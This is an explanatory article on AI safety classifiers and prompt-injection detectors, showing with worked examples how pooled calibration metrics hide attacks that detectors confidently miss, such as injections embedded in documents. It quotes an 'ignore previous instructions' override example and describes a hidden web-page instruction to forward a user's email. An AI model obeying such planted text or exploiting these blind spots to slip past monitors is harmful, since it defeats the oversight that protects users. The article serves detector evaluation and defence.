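# Confident false negatives in AI safety classifiers and the limits of aggregate calibration metrics

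## How safety classifiers produce scores and what calibration means

A safety classifier is a machine-learning model that scores text for attacks or harmful content. Researchers also call these classifiers guard models, detectors or monitors. Developers of chat assistants, email agents and other applications of large language models use them to decide which text to let through. Most produce a score between 0 and 1, and the application blocks text that scores at or above a fixed cut-off.

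Every classifier of this kind misses some attacks. A missed attack may score just below the cut-off, or it may score almost zero, so that the application treats it as plainly safe text. The second kind, a confident miss, is easy to overlook because evaluators often judge whether scores are trustworthy by a single figure, the expected calibration error. This figure averages over all inputs, so it can be low even for a classifier that gives near-zero scores to the attacks it misses.

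### Where the classifier sits

Attacks on language-model applications take two main forms. Meta's *Llama Prompt Guard 2 22M*, the model card of a small open classifier, defines jailbreaks as malicious instructions meant to override a model's built-in safety features. Prompt injections manipulate outside or user data so that the model carries out unintended instructions. For example, a web page might contain a hidden instruction for an assistant to forward its user's email. Other classifiers screen for harmful content itself, such as hate speech or advice on committing crimes.

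A classifier can check text at several points. It can score the user's prompt before the language model receives it and score the model's reply afterwards. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Calibration of LLM-Based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, call these tasks prompt classification and response classification. Agents need further checks because they call tools (a calendar, a search engine, a bank transfer) and act on the results. OpenAI's *Prompt Injection Detection*, part of the company's guardrail software, checks whether each tool call fits the user's request before the call is made, then checks the data the tool returns. In *Confidently Wrong*, Biswas (2026) studied a detector placed between untrusted material, such as documents, emails and tool outputs, and the model that will act on it.

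Safety classifiers differ in which text they score. Prompt Guard 2 screens prompts and is unsuited to judging replies, according to Mozilla.ai's documentation page *Prompt Guard 2*. OpenAI's moderation guide says that the service scores a tool call's arguments and the tool's output but ignores tool names and descriptions. An evaluator has to know which text the classifier scored before assessing the score.

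### Two ways of producing a score

Small encoder classifiers are the simpler kind. An encoder is a neural network that represents a whole text as a list of numbers. A final layer converts that list into one raw value, called a logit, for each label. Prompt Guard 2 has two labels, "benign" and "malicious", and comes in versions with 22 million and 86 million parameters, both far smaller than a chat model. The smaller version takes about 19 milliseconds to classify a text on a data-centre graphics chip. Both accept at most 512 tokens (words or pieces of words), so Meta advises splitting longer texts into segments.

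A function called the softmax turns the logits into positive numbers that add up to 1. With $z_a$ as the logit for "attack" and $z_b$ as the logit for "benign", the score is

$$p=\frac{e^{z_a}}{e^{z_a}+e^{z_b}}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(z_a-z_b)}}$$

The score depends only on the difference between the logits. If the benign logit exceeds the other by 2, the score is 0.12; if it exceeds it by 7, the score is 0.0009. A moderately wide gap is therefore enough to produce an extreme score. In the usage example on Meta's *Llama Prompt Guard 2* page, "Hello, world!" scores 0.001, and an instruction to ignore previous instructions and give unsafe advice scores 1.000.

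The other kind of classifier is itself a language model. The developer gives it a safety policy, the text to judge and an instruction to answer with a fixed word, such as "safe" or "unsafe". A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, so software can read the probability of each answer without generating any text. Liu and colleagues describe the usual calculation, which applies the softmax to the logits of the two answer tokens alone. Google built its ShieldGemma classifiers for this use, and its *Model Page* describes a scoring mode that predicts the probability of "Yes" or "No" as the next token.

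The calculation discards the probability the model gave to other words. Suppose a model puts 2% on "Yes", 8% on "No" and 90% on other words. The rescaled score is 0.2, the same as if the model had put 20% on "Yes" and 80% on "No". A milder version of this problem occurs when the discarded probability is on variants of the answer words. *Granite Guardian* (2024) addresses this by adding up the probabilities of every token containing "yes" or "no" among the most likely candidates.

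Some language-model guards give no such score. *DecipherGuard* (2025), a study of defences against jailbreaks, checked only whether the first line of Llama Guard's answer contained the word "unsafe", which gives a verdict but no score. A model can also write a confidence figure in its answer, as the one behind OpenAI's injection check does, but this is a different measurement from a token probability. When Biswas tested a general-purpose model as a judge, the score came from the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" rather than from a number the model reported.

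### The threshold and its errors

The threshold, written *t*, is the score at or above which the application flags an input. Users choose its value, and they have chosen different values even for the same classifier, such as Perspective, a web service that scores comments for toxicity and similar attributes. *ALERT* (2024), a safety benchmark for language models, marked a reply as unsafe if any attribute scored above 0.7, while *DecipherGuard* used a threshold of 0.5, so a text scoring 0.6 would be unsafe only under the second rule.

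The gap between thresholds can be far wider. Mozilla.ai's software for Prompt Guard 2 passes a prompt whenever "benign" is the more likely label, which amounts to a threshold of 0.5. Biswas chose a threshold that would flag 1% of a set of benign prompts, which was 0.004 for the 86-million-parameter version. The first set-up would pass an attack scoring 0.1 and the second would flag it, even though both use the same model.

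A made-up example shows the quantities that evaluators compute from scores and thresholds. A classifier with a threshold of 0.7 scores 1,000 inputs, of which 100 are attacks. The example uses only three different scores to keep the arithmetic short.

| Score | Attacks | Benign inputs | All inputs | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 27 | 873 | 900 | Pass |
| 0.40 | 25 | 25 | 50 | Pass |
| 0.90 | 48 | 2 | 50 | Flag |
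| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 | |

The base rate, the share of all inputs that are attacks, is 10%. A miss (or false negative) is an attack that the classifier passes. It misses 27 + 25 = 52 of the 100 attacks, so the miss rate is 52%. Many papers instead report recall, the share of attacks caught, which here is 48%. A false alarm (or false positive) is a benign input that the classifier flags. It flags 2 of the 900 benign inputs, so the false-alarm rate is 0.2%. Overall accuracy, the share of all inputs classified correctly, is 94.6%, even though the classifier misses most attacks.

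Moving the threshold reduces one type of error but increases the other. At a threshold of 0.3, the classifier would also catch the 25 attacks in the middle row but would raise 25 more false alarms. The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) summarises performance across all possible thresholds. It equals the chance that a randomly drawn attack scores higher than a randomly drawn benign input, with a tie counting as half. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect ranking. The classifier in the table has an AUROC of 0.86.

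AUROC measures discrimination, or how well the scores rank attacks above benign inputs. It does not depend on the scores' actual values. If a developer divided every score by 100, the ranking and the AUROC would stay the same, but a classifier with a threshold of 0.7 would no longer flag anything. Ferrer (2022) points out in *Analysis and Comparison of Classification Metrics* that using such measures in effect assumes somebody will pick the best threshold.

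OpenAI's results for its injection check show that AUROC, which measures ranking, can be high even when a classifier catches no attacks at a low false-alarm rate. With the default model, the AUROC is 0.9865, but recall at a 1% false-alarm rate is zero. The benchmark contains only 97 benign conversations, so a single false alarm would exceed the 1% limit. At least one benign conversation probably scored as high as any attack, so no threshold could exclude it and still catch an attack. Recall might be higher with a larger benign set.

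### Calibration and its usual measure

A classifier is calibrated if its scores match how often the inputs with those scores are attacks. For a calibrated classifier, 10% of the inputs scored 0.1 are attacks, as are 90% of the inputs scored 0.9. In the notation of *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026), perfect calibration means $\mathbb{E}[Y \mid Z]=Z$, where *Z* is the score and *Y* is 1 for a positive case (here, an attack) and 0 otherwise.

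Calibration and discrimination are separate properties. Ferrer gives the extreme case of a system that ignores its input and always outputs the base rate. Such a system would score all 1,000 inputs in the table 0.10. It would be perfectly calibrated but useless, because it couldn't distinguish harmful inputs from harmless ones.

Real scores rarely repeat exactly, so evaluators sort inputs into bins of similar score and compare averages. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between score and frequency, with each bin weighted by its size:

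$$\text{ECE}=\sum_{b}\frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|a_b-\bar p_b\bigr|$$

Here $n_b$ is the number of inputs in bin *b*, *N* is the number of inputs in all, $a_b$ is the share of attacks in the bin and $\bar p_b$ is the bin's average score. With three bins of equal width, each row of the earlier table falls into a bin of its own:

| Bin | Average score | Share of attacks | Gap | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
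| 0 to 0.33 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.90 | 0.018 |
| 0.33 to 0.67 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.005 |
| 0.67 to 1 | 0.90 | 0.96 | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.003 |

The contributions add up to an ECE of 0.026. The scores therefore differ from the observed frequencies by 2.6 percentage points on average, even though the classifier misses 52 of 100 attacks.

Papers on safety classifiers use the name ECE for two different calculations. The one above bins the attack score, and Ferrer identifies it as the original definition for two-class problems. Researchers later adapted it to problems with many classes by binning the classifier's confidence in its predicted label and comparing that confidence with how often the prediction is right. For a two-class classifier, this confidence is the larger of *p* and 1 − *p*, so an attack score of 0.01 becomes 99% confidence in "benign". Ferrer regrets that some papers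 apply this later version to two-class problems. Liu and colleagues do so in their tests of guard models, while Biswas bins the attack score.

Binning by confidence instead of score changes the result. In the example, the 900 inputs scoring 0.01 now have a confidence of 0.99 and the 50 inputs scoring 0.90 keep a confidence of 0.90, so both groups land in the top bin. Confidence is slightly too high for the "benign" verdicts, which are right 97% of the time, and too low for the "attack" verdicts, which are right 96% of the time. Inside one bin these errors partly cancel. The top bin contributes 0.015, the 50 middle inputs contribute 0.005 as before, and the ECE falls to 0.020 with no change in the classifier. *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* warns more generally that binning can hide errors of opposite sign within a bin. Anyone comparing ECE figures from two papers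 should first check which quantity each paper binned.

### How vendors describe their scores

A softmax output lies between 0 and 1, as a probability does, but the formula doesn't ensure that it matches an observed frequency. Whether it does depends on training and on any later correction, such as temperature scaling, which divides the logits by a constant. Vendors often encourage readers to treat the output as a probability anyway. Comet's *Prompt injection model* page, about the company's Opik Guard classifier, calls the softmax over its two answer tokens "a calibrated probability" and says that a score of 0.9 means 90% confidence "every time". For each training run, Comet lists accuracy, precision, recall, F1 and AUROC. The first four measure decisions made at a threshold and AUROC measures ranking, so none of them tests whether the scores are calibrated.

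Calibration also depends on the base rate, so no classifier can be calibrated every time. Suppose the classifier in the table received 9,000 benign inputs instead of 900, with the same spread of scores. The group scoring 0.90 would then contain 48 attacks and 20 benign inputs, and the share of attacks in it would drop from 96% to 71%.

Cloud providers tend to offer graded confidence levels. Google Cloud's *Model Armor overview* says the user picks a threshold, such as HIGH or LOW_AND_ABOVE, that represents how confident the product is that a prompt or response contains offending content. AWS's Bedrock guardrails sort inputs and outputs into four confidence levels, and AWS says a statement classified as hate with HIGH confidence is very likely to be hateful. Neither description gives a frequency for each level, so a customer cannot tell from it how many attacks to expect among inputs at the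 lowest level.

OpenAI is more cautious about its moderation scores, which it describes as the model's confidence. It asks developers to treat them as signals, not as automatic blocking decisions, and warns that policies relying on them may need recalibration when the underlying model changes. Mozilla.ai's *OpenAI moderation* page, which documents a software wrapper for the same service, is less cautious. It describes the scores as calibrated and calls them probabilities. Liu and colleagues excluded commercial moderation services from their calibration tests because, in their view, such scores cannot simply be interpreted as probabilities.

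### Confident and borderline misses

How a developer reads the scores matters most for the attacks that the classifier misses. The 52 misses in the example count equally towards the miss rate, but 25 of them scored 0.40 and 27 scored 0.01. Many applications have a further check that can catch the first group. *BanglaVeilGuard* (2026), a guard for Bangla-language prompts, refuses a prompt if its unsafe score is at least 0.43. If the score is lower but no label has a probability above 0.55, the prompt goes to review. Everything else passes. An attack with an unsafe score of 0.40 and no label above 0.55 would therefore go to review, while an attack labelled safe with 99% probability would pass.

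Biswas makes the same point about deferral, the practice of sending uncertain inputs to a person or a stronger check. A deferral rule based on the detector's own confidence lets confident misses through because they don't register as uncertain. In the example, a reviewer who read the 50 inputs scoring between 0.2 and the threshold would find 25 attacks. The other 27 missed attacks have the same score as 873 benign inputs, so finding them would mean reading nine-tenths of the traffic.

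## Why a low calibration error can coexist with missed attacks

Pooled ECE, which is computed over benign and harmful inputs together, can stay low despite many missed attacks for four reasons. Benign inputs outnumber attacks and dilute the misses. Errors in one part of the traffic can cancel opposite errors in another. The formula gives a miss the same weight as an equally confident false alarm. A detector can also be calibrated without being able to tell attacks from benign inputs at all. A different formula could regroup or reweight the errors, but no measure of calibration alone can reveal a lack of discrimination.

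### A detector that misses 40 of 100 attacks

Suppose a detector receives 10,000 inputs, of which 100 are attacks (a base rate of 1%), and gives each input a score of either 0.99 or 0.01. It flags 60 attacks and 1 benign input and passes everything else, so its miss rate is 40%.

ECE is easier to follow here in counts. The scores in a bin add up to the number of attacks they predict for that bin. With $P_b$ as this predicted number, $A_b$ as the actual number of attacks in the bin and $N$ as the number of inputs in all, the ECE formula from the previous section becomes

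$$\text{ECE}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_b\bigl|A_b-P_b\bigr|$$

| Score | Inputs | Predicted attacks | Actual attacks | Difference | Contribution to ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 9,939 | 99.39 | 40 | 59.39 | 0.00594 |
| 0.99 | 61 | 60.39 | 60 | 0.39 | 0.00004 |

The ECE is about 0.006. Most auditors would accept that, even though 40 attacks passed with a score of 0.01.

Surprisingly, the missed attacks lower the calibration error. The scores of the passed inputs correspond to an expected 99 attacks, but only 40 are present, so the scores are too high on average, and each missed attack narrows the gap. If the detector had also given 0.01 to the 60 attacks it caught, it would have missed all 100 attacks, and the expected number among the passed inputs would be 99.99. The ECE would fall to 0.0001, about one sixtieth of its current value.

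### How benign inputs dilute the misses

Biswas proves a general limit on how much confident misses can matter to the pooled figure: *m* of them among *N* inputs can add at most *m/N* to the ECE. The proof is short. Compare the real test set with an imaginary one in which the same *m* inputs have the same scores but are benign. The predicted numbers $P_b$ are identical in both sets. If bin *b* holds $m_b$ of the misses, its actual number of attacks differs between the sets by $m_b$, so the gap between actual and predicted numbers can differ by at most $m_b$. Adding up the bins gives

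$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_b\Bigl|\,\bigl|A_b-P_b\bigr|-\bigl|A_b-m_b-P_b\bigr|\,\Bigr|\;\le\;\frac{1}{N}\sum_b m_b=\frac{m}{N}$$

In the example, *m/N* is 0.004, and the 40 misses lower the ECE by that full amount. If those inputs had been benign, the ECE would have been 0.010.

Adding benign inputs does not make the misses any less confident. Biswas measures that confidence with *S*, the average of 1 − *p* over the missed attacks, which is 0.99 in the example. If every miss scores at most *e*, then *S* is at least 1 − *e*, however many benign inputs the test set contains. Biswas concludes that a detector can have a pooled ECE arbitrarily close to zero while its misses remain almost fully confident. This also requires accurate scores on the benign inputs. Adding more and more benign inputs scored 0.01 to the example would bring the ECE toward 0.01, not zero, because each one has an error of 0.01.

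The same bound shows when pooled ECE would reveal the misses. Suppose an evaluator tests the detector on 100 attacks and 100 benign inputs, and it raises no false alarms. The 40 misses are now a fifth of the data, and the ECE is 0.196. The detector is no worse than it was when the ECE was 0.006, so ECE figures are hard to compare between test sets with different shares of attacks.

A detector that gives every input a score of zero misses every attack, but its ECE equals the base rate of attacks, which is 0.01 when one input in a hundred is an attack and 0.0001 when one in ten thousand is. A small ECE may therefore be no better than the ECE of a detector that catches nothing. Biswas measured a pooled ECE of 0.062 for the larger Prompt Guard 2 model on a set where 60 of 838 inputs were attacks, and scoring every input zero would have given 0.072.

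A common complaint about ECE outside security is that averaging dilutes individual errors. *An Entropic Metric for Measuring Calibration of Machine Learning Models* (2025) notes that a single very wrong prediction may barely change the result. The paper adds that this may be reasonable in many uses, but less so for a model that predicts whether a patient has a disease.

### How errors in different slices cancel

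A slice is a defined part of the test data, such as one attack type, language or input format. Suppose 500 of the 10,000 inputs are documents, which include all 40 missed attacks, and the detector gives every document a score of 0.01. The table separates the passed inputs into documents and everything else.

| Passed inputs | Number | Predicted attacks | Actual attacks | Actual minus predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
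| Documents | 500 | 5.00 | 40 | +35.00 |
| Everything else | 9,439 | 94.39 | 0 | −94.39 |
| Together | 9,939 | 99.39 | 40 | −59.39 |

The scores are far too low for documents and slightly too high for everything else. Pooled ECE adds these errors before taking the absolute value, so 35 attacks' worth of underestimation cancels an equal amount of overestimation. The ECE is 0.070 for the documents alone and 0.010 for the rest. The average of the two, weighted by slice size, is 0.013, more than twice the pooled figure.

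At scores near zero, cancelling out missed attacks takes many benign inputs, because a benign input scored 0.01 can offset at most a hundredth of an attack. Hiding a shortfall of 35 attacks takes 3,500 such inputs, but they are common when 99% of all inputs are benign.

Even the separate figure for documents understates the problem. The detector misses every attack in the slice, yet its ECE of 0.07 looks like a moderate fault. The 460 benign documents dilute the 40 attacks, as the larger benign population did before, so the misses can add at most 40/500, or 0.08, to the ECE. By contrast, the attack-only error, the average distance of *p* from 1 over all attacks, is 0.99 for the documents.

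Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2026), in *Discovery of Hidden Miscalibration Regimes*, showed that opposite calibration errors can cancel out, using synthetic data with known true probabilities. They generated 10,000 points in three clusters and used the same formula for the model's score in each. The true log-odds were 1 lower than the score implied in one cluster, 1 higher in another and equal in the third. Where the score was 0.5, the true probabilities were 27%, 73% and 50%, which average 50% in clusters of equal size. The overall plot of frequency against score looked nearly perfect, while the plots for individual clusters showed large errors.

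Kobalczyk and van der Schaar focused mainly on cases where nobody knows the right slices beforehand. Their method learns to place inputs with similar calibration errors near each other, then averages the errors locally. On the three-cluster data, its estimates had a correlation of 0.95 with the true errors. They also applied it to twelve language models on four benchmarks, and the errors varied with the input in many settings, but not all. Some models were off by about the same amount throughout a dataset, while others had distinct pockets of overconfidence and underconfidence. These results suggest that an evaluator can't rely on the labels that happen to come with a dataset to find this fault. They don't indicate how often guards have it, because these were not tests of safety classifiers.

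### Why misses and false alarms count the same

Suppose two detectors output only 0 or 1, again with 100 attacks among 10,000 inputs. One misses 40 attacks and raises no false alarms. The other catches every attack but flags 40 benign inputs. Both have an ECE of 0.004, but an operator would hardly consider them equivalent, because the first lets 40 attacks reach the model and the second holds up 40 harmless messages. Another of Biswas's objections to pooled ECE is that it doesn't account for a trusted missed attack being the more harmful error.

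For detectors with only these two scores, ECE equals the share of inputs they get wrong, so it adds no information beyond accuracy. Most real detectors have more varied scores, but many cluster near 0 and 1, where ECE is close to the error rate. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) lists the related weakness that, when a model is highly accurate, ECE conflates calibration with sharpness, the tendency of scores to lie near the extremes. This weakness is relevant to detectors that receive mostly easy benign inputs, because they are highly accurate almost by default.

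ECE is also insensitive to how extreme a wrong verdict is. Martin-Maroto, Abderrahaman-Elena and de Polavieja (2026), in *Beyond ECE*, point out that it treats a gap of 0.05 the same way at 55% confidence and at 95%, although the gap raises errors from an expected 45 in 100 to 50 in the first case and doubles them from 5 to 10 in the second. Changing one missed attack's score from 0.01 to 0.0001 can alter the ECE by no more than 0.0099/*N*, where *N* is the number of test examples, even though the stated risk is 100 times lower.

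Martin-Maroto and colleagues prove that for any dataset with at least one wrong verdict, some set of scores keeps ECE below 1/*N* while making their measure of risk, the calibrated size ratio, arbitrarily large. The ratio is the sum of 1/(1 − confidence) over all wrong verdicts, divided by the number of inputs. It is about 1 for calibrated scores and higher for overconfident ones.

Heavier weights don't solve the problem if the evaluator still pools all the documents. In the example, the detector makes 41 wrong verdicts at 99% confidence, and each has a weight of 100. The pooled ratio is 4,100/10,000, or 0.41, which would suggest that the detector is underconfident. For the 500 documents alone, the ratio is 8. The weighting makes the fault obvious when these documents are evaluated separately, but in the pooled ratio the rest of the traffic still cancels it out.

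### Why calibration does not require discrimination

A detector can be perfectly calibrated without distinguishing attacks from other inputs. In Ferrer's extreme case, a system gives every input the base rate as its score. With 100 attacks in 10,000 inputs, it scores everything 0.01 and has an ECE of exactly zero. At any threshold above 0.01, it misses all 100 attacks, with an *S* of 0.99. Gopalan and Hu (2025) note in their survey of calibration theory, *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability*, that such a predictor is as perfectly calibrated as the best possible predictor. Any reasonable measure of loss would separate the two.

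The Brier score is one such measure. It is the average squared difference between the score and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 for an attack and 0 for a benign input, so lower is better. The meteorologist Allan Murphy showed in 1973 that it splits into three parts. In the notation used here, the version that Siegert, in *Simplifying and generalising Murphy’s Brier score decomposition*, derives is

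$$\text{Brier}=\underbrace{\sum_k\frac{n_k}{N}(a_k-p_k)^2}_{\text{reliability}}-\underbrace{\sum_k\frac{n_k}{N}(a_k-\mu)^2}_{\text{resolution}}+\underbrace{\mu(1-\mu)}_{\text{uncertainty}}$$

Here $n_k$ is the number of inputs with score $p_k$, $a_k$ is the share of those inputs that are attacks, and $\mu$ is the base rate. Reliability is a squared form of calibration error, so lower is better despite the name. Resolution is high when the detector sorts inputs into groups with very different shares of attacks. Uncertainty depends only on the base rate and is 0.0099 for every detector in the table below.

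| Detector | ECE | Reliability | Resolution | Brier score | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original (scores 0.01 and 0.99) | 0.006 | 0.00004 | 0.0058 | 0.0041 | 40% |
| Original, recalibrated | 0 | 0 | 0.0058 | 0.0041 | 40% |
| Always 0.01 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.0099 | 100% |
| Always 0 | 0.010 | 0.0001 | 0 | 0.0100 | 100% |
| Perfect | 0 | 0 | 0.0099 | 0 | 0% |

The miss rates are for a threshold of 0.5. The constant detectors have zero resolution, and the original detector has a resolution of 0.0058 out of a possible 0.0099.

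Siegert shows that the reliability term equals how much the Brier score would improve if each score were replaced with its observed frequency. For the original detector, this would reduce the Brier score of 0.0041 by 0.00004, less than 1%. The recalibrated version gives 0.004 to the inputs it passes and 0.984 to those it flags, and its ECE is zero. It misses the same 40 attacks with slightly more confidence, as *S* rises from 0.990 to 0.996.

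The Brier score also pools attacks and benign inputs, so it can look reassuring when attacks are rare. A detector that always outputs zero scores 0.010, where zero is perfect. Prati and Johari (2026), in *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking*, prove that within a family of Brier-type measures, the only ones unaffected by how common each class is are those built from the separate errors on each class, without the base rate. For the original detector, the average squared error is 0.39 on attacks and 0.0002 on benign inputs.

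### When a confident miss is not a calibration failure

The recalibrated detector complicates the argument against ECE. It gives 40 attacks near-zero scores and misses them, but its ECE of zero is correct. Of the inputs it scores 0.004, 0.4% are attacks, as calibration requires.

Calibration and confidence on misses answer different questions about the same data. Brown (2002), in *Verification of Precipitation Forecasts*, explains the difference with a framework that Murphy and Robert Winkler introduced in 1987 for weather forecasts. The joint distribution of scores *Z* and outcomes *Y* can be written in two ways:

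$$P(Z,Y)=P(Y\mid Z)\,P(Z)=P(Z\mid Y)\,P(Y)$$

Calibration concerns $P(Y\mid Z)$, which is how often inputs with a given score are attacks. The miss rate, *S* and the attack-only error concern $P(Z\mid Y=1)$, the distribution of scores that attacks receive. A user of the detector sees only the score and needs to know how likely it is that the input is an attack. Someone assessing the defence wants to know what happens to attacks.

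The base rate connects the two. Pleiss, Raghavan and colleagues (2017), in *On Fairness and Calibration*, use the fact that for a calibrated classifier

$$\text{average of }(1-p)\text{ over attacks}=\frac{1-\mu}{\mu}\times\text{average of }p\text{ over benign inputs}$$

A perfectly calibrated detector's scores add up to the number of attacks, so the total amount by which attacks score below 1 equals the total score of the benign inputs. At a base rate of 1%, there are 99 benign inputs for every attack. If the benign inputs score only 0.005 on average, the attacks score 99 × 0.005 = 0.495 below 1 on average, which is the attack-only error.

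A large error on attacks is therefore weak evidence of miscalibration when attacks are rare. The same is true when studies compare calibration error between classes. *An Empirical Analysis of Calibration and Selective Prediction* (2026) tested classifiers of clinical conditions. It found much higher error for the rare positive class than for the negative class and concluded that calibration failures were concentrated in the positive class. If each class's error was calculated only from cases that truly belong to that class, part of this gap would appear even with calibrated scores. Giving positive cases more weight in training reduced their error but moved some of it to the negative class.

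*A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness* (2020) proves that if scores are calibrated and inputs scoring below a threshold *t* pass, attacks make up less than a share *t* of the inputs that pass. This limits the miss rate only indirectly. Among *N* inputs with a base rate of *μ*, there are *μN* attacks and fewer than *tN* can pass, so the miss rate is below *t/μ*. When the threshold is at or above the base rate, this bound doesn't rule out missing every attack. With a base rate of 1%, a threshold of 0.001 would keep the miss rate under 10%. But the recalibrated detector never gives a score below 0.004, so it would meet that limit by flagging all 10,000 inputs.

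Some confident misses are calibration failures. The original detector scored every document 0.01, although 8% of them were attacks. A user who knew an input was a document had good reason to distrust its score. So whether the misses count as miscalibrated depends on which inputs the evaluator groups together.

### What calibration within slices can and cannot repair

Multicalibration is a stronger requirement that addresses this dependence on grouping. A classifier is multicalibrated for a chosen collection of groups if its scores are calibrated within every one of them, and the groups may overlap. For each group *g* and each score *v*,

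$$\mathbb{E}[\,Y\mid Z=v,\;X\in g\,]=v$$

where *X* is the input. Gopalan and Hu motivate it with a model that predicts disease accurately overall but is miscalibrated for patients with an uncommon medical history. They are too few to affect the overall error much, yet nobody should trust the model's predictions for them.

If documents are one of the chosen groups, the detector in the example can no longer offset their errors against other traffic. It could satisfy the requirement by scoring all 500 documents 0.08. This would be an improvement, since it would alert users that documents are eight times as risky as the old score implied. But the score would not distinguish the 40 attacks from the 460 benign documents. At a threshold of 0.5, the detector would pass all 500 with an *S* of 0.92, and at 0.05 it would flag them all. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (2026) observes that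 the requirement can still permit coarse scores of this kind. The requirement also does not directly protect groups that were not chosen.

Measures of multicalibration can also hide missed attacks. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* defines the error as the largest ECE of any group after weighting by the group's size. In the example, this weighting shrinks the documents' error from 0.07 to 0.0035, below the weighted error of 0.0095 for everything else, so the slice with no misses appears worse. An evaluator looking for missed attacks should use each slice's unweighted ECE.

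Meeting the requirement can also take more data. The same paper proves that halving the permitted error takes roughly eight times as many samples when the number of groups may grow as that error shrinks, compared with four times for ordinary calibration. For a fixed, short list of groups, it also takes roughly four times as many, although each added group can increase the total.

Even a detector that is calibrated in every slice will usually give attacks higher scores in some slices than in others. *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) proves that three conditions can all hold for two groups only if prediction is perfect or the groups have the same base rate: calibration within each group, equal average scores for the groups' positive cases, and equal average scores for their negative cases. The paper is about fairness,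 including a dispute over COMPAS, a tool that estimates whether defendants will reoffend. Critics of COMPAS compared errors among people with the same outcome, while its defenders compared how often people with the same score reoffended.

Under the equation from Pleiss and colleagues, in a calibrated group with base rate *μ*, the average shortfall of positive cases (how far their scores fall below 1) is (1 − *μ*)/*μ* times the average score of negative cases. Two groups with different base rates can therefore share both averages only if both are zero, which means perfect prediction. In the example, the base rate is 8% for documents and 0.6% for everything else, so an imperfect detector that is calibrated in both slices must give attacks or benign inputs different average scores in each.

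The conflict arises only when all three conditions are required. Pleiss and colleagues show that a classifier can be calibrated and have equal average scores for attacks across groups if the averages for benign inputs are allowed to differ. Their method is unattractive, though, because it replaces the scores of randomly chosen members of the group on which the classifier does better with that group's base rate. For a detector, this would mean discarding useful scores on direct prompts so that it performed as poorly on them as on documents.

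### What a low calibration error is good for

Calibrated scores let people make decisions based on how bad each kind of error is. Gopalan and Hu use the example of a rain forecast. Carrying an umbrella on a dry day has a penalty of 0.1, and being caught without one in the rain has a penalty of 0.9. If the forecast is calibrated and is the person's only information, the best policy is to carry an umbrella whenever the chance of rain is at least 10%. Someone with different penalties can use the same forecast with a different cut-off.

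Small calibration errors in a detector's near-zero scores can greatly affect such decisions. Suppose a miss is 100 times as harmful as a false alarm, so that any input with at least a 1-in-101 chance of being an attack is worth flagging. The original detector's lowest score, 0.01, is just above that threshold, so a user who trusted it would flag all 10,000 inputs and raise 9,900 false alarms. With the recalibrated score of 0.004, the user would pass the lowest-scoring inputs and miss 40 attacks, which is as harmful as 4,000 false alarms, so an ECE of 0.006 more than doubled the harm.

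ECE is also good at detecting scores that are consistently wrong. Scores can become so when developers discard benign examples to balance the training data, because attacks are then far more common in training than in real use. *The Hidden Cost of Resampling* (2026) measured this effect on ensembles of decision trees using five datasets, none of them about AI safety. On one with 70 negative cases for each positive, discarding negatives raised ECE from 0.008 to 0.395. A control experiment attributed most of that increase to the small size of the remaining training set, about 50 examples. But ECE also rose on the other four datasets, reaching 0.123 on one that kept about 18,700 training examples. A safety classifier with this fault could rank attacks well and miss few of them, yet anyone who set its threshold by weighing the harm of a missed attack against that of a false alarm would flag far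 too much benign traffic.

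## Choosing measures that show confident misses and their cost

An evaluator who wants to see how a detector handles attacks has to score attacks separately from benign inputs or give extra weight to confident errors. Many published measures do one or the other. They capture different things, and each can give some bad detectors a good score.

The table below shows these measures for three made-up detectors with a threshold of 0.5. All three receive the 10,000 inputs from the previous section, which include 100 attacks.

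- Detector A is the original detector from that section. It catches 60 attacks with scores of 0.99 and misses 40, all in documents, with scores of 0.01. It also raises one false alarm.
- Detector B is the same, except that it scores the 40 missed attacks 0.40.
- Detector C scores every input 1.

In the formulas, $n_+$ is the number of attacks, $n_M$ is the number of missed attacks and *N* is the number of all inputs.

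| Measure | Formula | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miss rate | $n_M/n_+$ | 40% | 40% | 0% |
| False-alarm rate | flagged benign inputs / all benign inputs | 0.01% | 0.01% | 100% |
| Confidence on misses (*S*) | $\frac{1}{n_M}\sum_{\text{misses}}(1-p)$ | 0.99 | 0.60 | undefined |
| Attack-only error | $\frac{1}{n_+}\sum_{\text{attacks}}(1-p)$ | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Brier score on attacks | $\frac{1}{n_+}\sum_{\text{attacks}}(1-p)^2$ | 0.39 | 0.14 | 0 |
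| Log loss on attacks | $-\frac{1}{n_+}\sum_{\text{attacks}}\ln p$ | 1.85 | 0.37 | 0 |
| ECE on attacks (binned by confidence) | $\sum_b\frac{n_b}{n_+}\lvert\text{accuracy}_b-\text{confidence}_b\rvert$ | 0.39 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Errors with over 90% confidence | such errors / *N* | 0.41% | 0.01% | 99% |
| Worst-slice ECE | $\max_g \text{ECE}_g$ over slices *g* | 0.07 | 0.06 | 0.99 |
| Pooled ECE | as in the previous section | 0.006 | 0.012 | 0.99 |

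Pooled ECE is twice as high for B as for A, even though A's misses are far more confident. This happens because only A's misses share a bin with benign inputs, where the two groups' errors offset each other. Measures computed on attacks alone avoid this problem, but those that are defined for C give it a perfect result, so any such measure should be reported with a figure for benign inputs.

### Miss rate by slice

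The miss rate is the most direct measure of how many attacks get through, but it is easily changed by the mix of attacks in the test set. Detector A misses all 40 attacks in documents and none of the 60 elsewhere, so its overall miss rate is 40%. If the test set had contained 400 attacks outside documents instead of 60, the same detector's overall miss rate would have been 9%. Its separate miss rates for attacks inside and outside documents would still have been 100% and 0%.

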